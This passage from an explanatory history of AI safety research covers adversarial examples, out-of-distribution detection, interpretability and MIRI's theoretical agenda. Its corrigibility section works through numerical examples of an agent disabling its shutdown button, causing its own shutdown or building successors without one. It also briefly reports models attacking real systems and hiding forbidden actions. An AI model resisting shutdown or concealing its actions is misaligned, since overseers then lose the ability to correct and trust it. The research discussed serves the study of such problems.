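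*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow's linear explanation by following a network's output along the line from an ordinary picture to its adversarial version. If the explanation were right, the output would change at a constant rate. Instead, the rate changed repeatedly, and more often than along a line in a random direction. The way many small changes add up still explains why large inputs are vulnerable, but networks are less linear than Goodfellow's explanation requires.

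The fast attack also made a defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training and taught the network to label them correctly. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining wrong answers was 81.4%. They also tried units that respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. A network of these got 55.4% of altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, so its mistakes were easy to spot. Such networks generalise poorly, though, and the team could not train deep versions that worked well. They came to suspect that networks are easy to fool because of the same properties that make them easy to train.

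### Patterns that people cannot see

Both of these explanations treat adversarial examples as a defect of the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute them to the data instead. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every picture. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. People cannot see these features, but training does not exclude them, because it favours anything that predicts the label.

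In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random label for each photograph in a training set, changed the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network gave it that label, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", for example. To a person, the new labels looked like nonsense. The researchers trained a new network on only these photographs, then tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones from CIFAR-10, a set with ten categories. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

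In a stricter version of the experiment, they relabelled the images by a fixed rule, so every dog, for instance, was labelled a cat. Everything a person could see in the images now matched the wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would do worse than chance on the real test. The trained network scored 43.7%, so the invisible changes must carry real information that a network can use to recognise cats. This would also explain why the same adversarial examples fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar features.

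Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes, and cited some made by Preetum Nakkiran from which no new network could learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls this second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training, and finds that the invisible ones do badly outside the labelling task. The title of the 2019 paper therefore claims too much, but the relabelling experiment still showed that a network can do well on a test by means its designers did not intend.

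This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the argument about smiles, because an image classifier can pass 10,000 tests by using patterns that no person would count as part of being a dog. However, a classifier has no goals, and labelling dogs is very different from making people happy.

### The knocked-over stop sign

By 2018 researchers had written many papers on defending classifiers against invisible changes to their inputs, and much of this work was justified by the danger to self-driving cars and other products. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product that an attacker could harm only by making an invisible change, but found none. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter crop the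 video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. Spammers write their messages from scratch instead of subtly altering existing ones.

Gilmer and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker may not have to alter a picture at all. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong, the attacker can keep submitting ordinary pictures until one is misclassified. Many defences made this easier by raising the error rate on ordinary pictures. Defences were also hard to evaluate, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly. Nicholas Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

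Researchers then tested the strongest known defence for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it with small changes, by drawing a straight line across each digit at a random angle. Anyone could still read the digits. The attack required no knowledge of the network and typically took six tries to produce an error.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and the fast gradient sign method finds them almost every time. He also defended studying small changes as basic research. In 2014 he and his colleagues had meant them as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would also work on harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training on the toy problem itself, and they did not work on harder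 ones.

Gilmer and colleagues were right about stop signs, but the case for studying adversarial examples as a problem of powerful AI does not depend on a human attacker. They describe the phenomenon as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. If one AI system learns to judge results and a second searches for whatever the first scores highest, the second can exploit the first's errors without anyone intending it, and a more capable system would search better. In a 2017 blog post that Goodfellow co-wrote, OpenAI presented adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that people could work on right away. Most people in the field studied them for more ordinary reasons, such as security or curiosity about how networks learn.

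Researchers had found no general fix by 2026 and still disagreed about the causes. Theorists had turned to proving how widespread the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, covers networks built from sliding filters, as AlexNet was.

### Unfamiliar pictures

Classifiers can also go wrong when nobody is trying to fool them, for example when the data they meet in use differs from the data they learned from. This difference is called distributional shift. A classifier with no output for "none of these" can give a confident answer to an unfamiliar picture instead of spreading its probabilities evenly. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a network trained on digits, and for 98% of the inputs it gave some digit a probability above one half. Its average confidence in these answers was 92.8%.

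Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that these inflated probabilities are still informative. Their method flags an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, and it needs no extra training. It works because that probability, though it may be far too high, tends to be higher for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones.

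They measured the method by its AUROC to avoid picking a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher top probability than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Average top probability on these | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories | Landscapes, rooms and other scenes | 72% | 95% |
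| Photographs, 100 categories | The same scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still accept many unfamiliar pictures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports a case in which the baseline, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. An improved method, ODIN, cut this to 4.3%. The baseline was also weaker when unfamiliar material resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on a program trained to mark parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, and got an AUROC of 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts, which read more like newspaper prose.

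Hendrycks and Gimpel gave AI safety as one of their reasons, and cited a list of five safety problems, published earlier that year, that included distributional shift. Hendrycks cared about safety enough to later co-found the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. But the topic spread far beyond people who shared that concern, because a hospital, for example, could want a warning about unfamiliar X-rays whatever its views on superintelligence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and that its simple method was still hard to beat five years later. Such work belongs to the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review.

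### Google Photos

The most notorious failure of the period happened in a product, Google's Photos app, which launched in May 2015 and sorted users' pictures by what they showed. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that the app had put pictures of him and a friend, who are both black, into an album labelled "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within hours, and the company apologised and removed the label.

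Two former Google employees told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the training set had not contained enough pictures of black people. If so, this was an ordinary case of distributional shift, in which the product's users differed from the people in its training data. Normal testing would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because test pictures from the same collection have the same gap. Standard training also penalises every wrong label by the same formula, so confusing a person with a gorilla is penalised no more heavily than confusing two breeds of terrier, even though the people who built the app would have considered the first error vastly worse.

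A confidence threshold might have held back some of the labels, but not reliably. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, wrong answers on photographs from ten categories had an average confidence of 80%.

Google's long-term fix was to block the label "gorilla". When *Wired* tested the app in January 2018 with tens of thousands of pictures, the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". The *New York Times* got the same result for gorillas in 2023. Despite its resources, Google had evidently preferred to block the label for eight years rather than risk repeating the mistake.

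### Looking inside the network

Since tests can miss so much, it would help to see what a network has learned, which Amodei had called the linchpin in 2013. Interpretability research tries to do this by working out what a neural network computes internally. Its first results on vision networks were mixed.

Each neuron, or unit inside a network, produces a number for each picture. Researchers had often collected the pictures that produced a neuron's highest numbers and looked for a common theme, such as white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with randomly weighted sums of many neurons' outputs and found themes that were just as clear. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole pattern of activity and that single neurons have no special role. If they were right, individual neurons were the wrong units to study for anyone trying to understand a network.

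In June 2015 three Google employees, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, published pictures that made the subject briefly famous. Their program, DeepDream, uses the same calculation as an adversarial attack. It changes a picture step by step to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of the network already responds to. Dogs' faces and pagodas appeared in pictures of clouds. The method also revealed a flaw that no test score would have shown. When they started from noise and asked for dumbbells, the network produced dumbbells with muscular arms attached, presumably because its training pictures had rarely shown one without a weightlifter.

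Changing pixels freely to excite a neuron usually produces meaningless speckle, much like the invisible pattern that turned the panda into a gibbon. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert dealt with this by shifting and rotating the picture slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still excited the neuron after these changes could build up. The real photographs that most excited one neuron showed baseballs, but the artificial picture showed stripes, which suggests that the neuron responds to the stitching. They also revisited the random mixtures of neurons and found that these often seem meaningful, though less often than single neurons.

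### How GoogLeNet recognises a car

By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where he, Nick Cammarata and others began a series of articles called *Circuits*. They wanted to explain what a network's features are and how the network computes them. They studied GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the same network that had misclassified the panda.

One of their circuits recognises cars. One layer of the network has separate neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and each responds wherever its pattern appears in the picture. A neuron in the next layer combines their outputs using a small grid of weights for each, which the researchers could read directly. The weights for windows are positive in the upper part of the grid and negative in the lower part. The weights for wheels follow the opposite pattern, and those for car bodies are mostly positive. The neuron therefore responds to windows above and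 wheels below.

In an invented example, the windows and the wheels each give a response of 3, and the weights are +1 in the half of the grid where each part belongs and −1 in the other half. An upright car then scores 3 + 3 = 6. An upside-down car scores −3 − 3 = −6, and the neuron outputs zero because these networks replace negative values with zero. Anyone can check a prediction like this by turning a photograph upside down, which makes the explanation much better than a merely plausible account of what the network detects.

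In the next layer, the network spread its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The team had also found a neuron that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They suspected that a network with more features than neurons stores several unrelated features in the same neuron, and they called this superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same part of a picture, so sharing neurons reduces accuracy only slightly, but it makes the network harder to understand.

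Olah had the clearest interest in powerful AI of all the vision researchers. He co-wrote the 2016 list of five problems and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, wrote up Olah's views for the AI Alignment Forum. Olah hoped that people would one day be able to audit advanced systems by inspecting their workings, and catch dangerous ones before they did harm.

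### Reading neurons in 2026

Worry about superposition shaped the field for years. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into cleaner features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1 and concluded that flaws in its design had tangled its late layers, and that weak tools had made the tangling look worse. With later improvements to the design, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network.

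The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, but research on language models gives it some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, found that they could describe a model's computation with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the Gospels, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

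*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers evidence on the other side. It reports that in AlexNet, where Szegedy and colleagues made their original observation, certain combinations of neurons explain the network better than single neurons do. This need not contradict Cammarata, who blames old designs, since AlexNet's is even older. A different problem is the number of neurons, because even if each one makes sense by itself, somebody has to understand how they all work together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that in the one model they measured, only a small share of neurons matters at any one moment. In an informal test of 23 models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that this share shrinks as models grow,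 but the number of neurons that matter still rises. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word or word fragment as the smallest.

Neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons with an AI agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained for the purpose.

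The large laboratories have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

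Part of the reason is that the need has become urgent. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and investigators want to know what was going on inside them at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language have proved easier to develop than a full account of its mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses them to monitor its models in production. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

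## From 2013: mathematical work on perfectly rational machines

Researchers could run an image classifier and watch it fail, but MIRI had no comparable system to test. In 2013 no AI system understood that it had an off switch, let alone how to disable it. MIRI therefore studied idealised agents on paper, machines that always take the action with the highest expected utility, and tried to work out how to make even these safe. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented MIRI's plan, with a supporting paper for each of six problems.

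### Why theory came first

In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein justified the plan by comparing AI with the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by following every possible line of moves to the end of the game. No computer has time to do this, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought AI as a whole had no equivalent, because nobody could say what a machine should compute to act well in the real world, even with unlimited time.

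They conceded that engineers often build things that work before anyone has a theory of them, but they considered this too dangerous with a superintelligence. Like Yudkowsky, they did not trust testing alone. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the parts its designers thought relevant.

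A revised version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists four tests for choosing problems. A problem qualified if researchers could make progress on it right away, few others were working on it, solving it would help with safety in particular, and people could not safely leave it to future AI systems. For example, a machine with a reason to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to research how to remove that reason. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, although they called it crucial, because it already had a lively research community.

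| Problem | Open question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How should a machine reason about a world that contains the machine itself? | Its goal is to make diamond, defined by atoms, but it learns that physics is quantum mechanical |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a program did something that it will not in fact do? | A program plays a game against an exact copy of itself |
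| Logical uncertainty | How sure should a machine be of a claim that it has no time to check? | It knows every part of a contraption but not where the ball will come out |
| Vingean reflection | How can a machine trust a successor more intelligent than itself? | It is about to rewrite its own program |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a machine whose goals are wrong? | Its programmers want to switch it off |
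| Value learning | How can a machine learn what people want? | After training on scenes of happy people, it builds smiling puppets |

The decision-theory example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal. But two identical programs must choose alike, so they either both cooperate or both betray. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that takes such logical connections into account, including when the copy is imperfect or written in another programming language. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made some progress by designing programs that read each other's code and base their choice on what they can prove about the opponent. Some of these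 programs reliably cooperate with each other and cannot be exploited.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that work like this could also help people build more capable AI. They expected it to help far more with making AI safe, because poorly understood methods might be enough to build a superintelligence but not to control one.

### The shutdown problem

In October 2013 Yudkowsky asked Steinhardt for a self-modifying agent with no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (2015) formulated this request mathematically. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the paper with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute.

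Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. Such a machine lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it makes sure that any machine it builds is corrigible too. They thought that failing to make a machine corrigible would be reason enough to abandon a project. They studied the shutdown button as the simplest case and did not expect anyone to use their formulas in a real shutdown button.

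Their model has three steps. The machine takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to describe what they want the machine to do, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards the machine for shutting down safely. The task is to combine them into one function, U, that meets five conditions:

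1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 1, and the programmers press the button half the time. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected utility is

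0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Disabling the button guarantees the machine a utility of 10, so it will disable the button unless doing so reduces that by more than 4.5. If the programmers make shutdown worth 20 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 15 to the machine, and pressing the button itself is worth 20. A machine that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

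Making shutdown worth exactly 10 solves the problem only as long as normal operation is also worth 10. If the machine wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from normal operation, it again has a reason to protect itself. Armstrong's answer, called utility indifference, is a correcting term that changes with the machine's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the combined utility is

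U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where a is the machine's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first expectation is the utility the machine expects from normal operation after action a, and the second is the utility it expects from shutdown. The correcting term adds the difference to the utility of shutdown. In the example f is 10 − 1 = 9, so shutdown is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as normal operation. If disabling the button lowers utility by even 0.1, the machine doesn't disable it. Once someone has pressed the button, the 9 is a fixed bonus that no later action can change, so the machine does whatever scores highest under U_S, which is to shut down.

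### Why indifference fails

The correcting term removes the machine's incentive to influence whether the button is pressed, but also any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that writes the software for heavy equipment on a building site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software with a shutdown function is worth 10 to the machine in normal operation and 1 in shutdown. Leaving the function out saves a little time, so normal operation is worth 10.01, but the equipment will keep running after a shutdown, which is worth −1,000 under U_S.

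| | With shutdown function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation (U_N) | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown (U_S) | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term (f) | 9 | 1,010.01 |
| Shutdown after correction | 10 | 10.01 |

The machine leaves the function out. The correcting term fully compensates it for any damage this would do after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that the machine will never accept any loss of normal utility, however small, to preserve its own shutdown behaviour or that of the machines it builds. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like a machine that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody ever will press it, and such a machine has no reason to prepare for a shutdown.

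The same false certainty can also lead the machine to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the machine could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. When it calculates what each option is worth, it assumes the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, an unpressed button means heads. It therefore values building the arm at 10, and builds it. Such a machine could take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes.

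Soares and colleagues thought a better theory of "what would happen if" questions might fix the second failure. The first looked harder to fix because the method depends on the compensation that causes it. They also pointed out that nobody knew how to write U_S, the utility function for shutting down. A machine putting up a building might endanger people if it stopped its cranes at once, but if it had to dismantle its work first, parts of it would need to keep running for days.

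They rejected two simpler remedies. One was to penalize the machine for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A machine that gains from misleading people would then look for ways to do it that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element. This is a good argument against relying on penalties alone, but it sets a very high standard, since engineers routinely add safeguards to designs they cannot perfect.

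The other remedy was to make the machine uncertain about its utility function, an idea researchers at Berkeley developed in 2016 as the off-switch game. Soares and colleagues objected that the programmers might give the machine the wrong rule for resolving that uncertainty. If the programmers tell it to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction, it may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

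The article *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, describes later attempts. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and MIRI's Jessica Taylor suggested that the machine should ignore all the causes of a button press in its calculations. It would then have no reason to connect the button to a coin. But the button is connected to other events, and a machine that ignores this may badly misjudge its world.

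Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had more success with an easier problem. They studied whether reinforcement learners that cannot modify themselves learn from interruptions to avoid being interrupted. Standard Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, does not, because it values each situation by the best action available, even if someone often interrupts it there. A related method called Sarsa learns from the actions the system actually takes, so it can learn to avoid places where interruptions happen, though a small change fixes this. The result applies to real algorithms, but only because they cannot do what worried Yudkowsky, which is to remove the button from their own code.

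### Betting on the digits of pi

A machine that maximises expected utility needs a probability for every outcome, including the outcomes of calculations it has not finished. Ordinary probability theory cannot supply probabilities for unfinished calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2 in the logician's sense, as every true statement does. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the claim, if it is true, as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not done the calculation should give the claim a probability of about 10%.

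The MIRI team's solution treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the machine sets prices, and a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs, and imaginary traders buy and sell shares at the machine's prices. The machine is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

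Suppose, for example, that the machine sets a price of 30 cents on "this digit is a 7" for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader can sell it a share each time, collecting 30 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. Over enough digits the profit grows without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep its price at 30 cents. Its price for distant digits must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method can predict them any better.

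Traders can also profit if two statements contradict each other and their prices add up to more than a dollar. The machine therefore has to learn to detect contradictions before it can prove either statement. The traders' computing power must be limited, because a trader with unlimited time could calculate every digit and never lose, and the machine could protect itself only by knowing all of mathematics.

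Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. Their algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader does not trade. Many other desirable properties follow from the single requirement that defines a logical inductor, which is a good sign that the requirement captures something real about sound reasoning.

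Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it has no way to select which questions are worth computing, and its estimates may take an extremely long time to become good.

### Trusting a successor

A machine that improves itself has to decide whether to trust the new version. It cannot predict everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would be no more intelligent than the old one. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the machine to be able to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too.

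This argument fails in formal logic. Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no consistent system of mathematics above a basic level of strength can prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that acts only on proofs therefore cannot approve a successor with the same rules of proof. It could approve one with weaker rules, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

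People often hand over important work without formal proof that their successors are reliable. But Soares and Fallenstein expected such a momentous decision to call for something close to formal verification, which engineers already use for autopilots. They also noted that much of the difficulty carries over to early attempts at reasoning with probabilities. Logical inductors do better because they learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones without running into paradoxes, though this is still far from a guarantee about any particular successor.

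### Would it apply to real systems?

None of this mathematics describes a neural network like AlexNet. That became a practical problem for MIRI in 2016, when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work before making a grant. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. The review's technical advisers were Christiano, Olah, Steinhardt and Amodei. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about the same questions three years earlier. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

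Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It singled out one paper as impressive, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on how a proof-checking program can reason about itself. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth before almost anyone else, and thought MIRI's unusual pessimism was useful to the field.

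Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI, but in 2016 he made the best case for working on something else. He argued that people might build human-level AI, which he called "prosaic" AI, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought nobody would know how to align such a system and that building it would not necessarily teach them, so he concluded that prosaic AI was a natural priority for alignment research. His argument undercut MIRI's main reason for starting with idealised agents, because if existing methods might lead to powerful AI, researchers could already study those methods.

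Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, gave the objection in more detail. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or even explain a fault in a real AI system. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He gave MIRI's theoretical work about a 10% chance of being very helpful. His criticism did not cover the whole agenda. Corrigibility and value learning had attracted academic researchers, including some at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and he considered the decision theory a significant advance in philosophy.

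Soares and Fallenstein had already answered the charge of irrelevance in MIRI's agenda, writing that all work done in advance runs this risk and that the alternative was to produce the necessary theory at the last minute. They never expected anyone to run their idealised algorithms, just as programmers don't run Shannon's perfect chess player. MIRI (2016) replied that most of the criticisms of the research's quality were reasonable, but that two of the papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction.

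This reply looked better a year later, after a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research but now saw a "nontrivial chance" that it would prove extremely valuable. The review showed that MIRI could produce first-rate mathematics, but it did not address Christiano's and Dewey's doubts that such mathematics would apply to the machines people were going to build.

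### What became of the programme

MIRI had already begun to hedge in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the new agenda's eight research areas for systems that learn. MIRI named the older agenda "Agent Foundations" to tell the two apart.

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new programme with much more engineering. From 2018 it kept most new results unpublished by default, partly because it feared they could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and this left outsiders with little to judge. In December 2020 Soares, who had been MIRI's executive director for several years, wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. He was not referring to the older theoretical research, which MIRI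 continued to support on a smaller scale.

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected after the release of ChatGPT. It had once hoped to solve the problem with a few mathematicians, but its main aim was now to gain time through an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

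Other researchers took up the shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. In 2025 he proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Together with some other conditions, this makes an agent ignore the probabilities of running for a longer or shorter time. The agent would then gain nothing by disabling the shutdown button, because doing so changes only those probabilities. It could still do useful work, since it would try to do well for each length of time it might run. This result concerns agents that already have such preferences, so a developer would still have to show that training produces them.

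Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, keeps the safety goals separate from the task reward and weights them so heavily that the task can never override them. He proved that this works even if the machine learns its goals slightly wrong. But he also proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will remain safe after someone has hacked it. This check is manageable only over a limited number of steps.

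## 2014 and 2015: a book, an open letter and the first grants

While MIRI was working towards its agenda, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known professors of AI, took up the same worry in public. He had co-written the field's standard textbook, so his colleagues could hardly call him an outsider. On 9 August 2013, at a major international AI conference in Beijing, he chaired a panel on what would happen if AI research succeeded.

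In *The Future of AI*, his slides for the panel, Russell started from his audience's existing beliefs that AI researchers try to make machines more intelligent, that more intelligence is better, and that they will succeed. He then quoted Good's remark about the last invention people need ever make, and added that success would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He did not explain how this could happen or give a probability, and he ended with questions about the best and worst cases and whether researchers could affect the outcome.

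In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2013) recalled that the hall in Beijing was full, even on a Friday afternoon. She and the other panellists argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One of them said that catastrophes destroy only some group of people, never everyone, and Bryson answered that the groups were getting bigger. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to follow the example of the scientists who had pressed the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had done with nuclear weapons.

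In April 2014 Russell took the argument to the general public in an article written with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The *Independent* ran it under Hawking's name as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a reference to a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and repeated Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. This makes superintelligence possible but leaves open whether it is 20 years away or 500. If aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, the four wrote, people would not simply promise to leave the lights on, but that was roughly how they were responding to AI.

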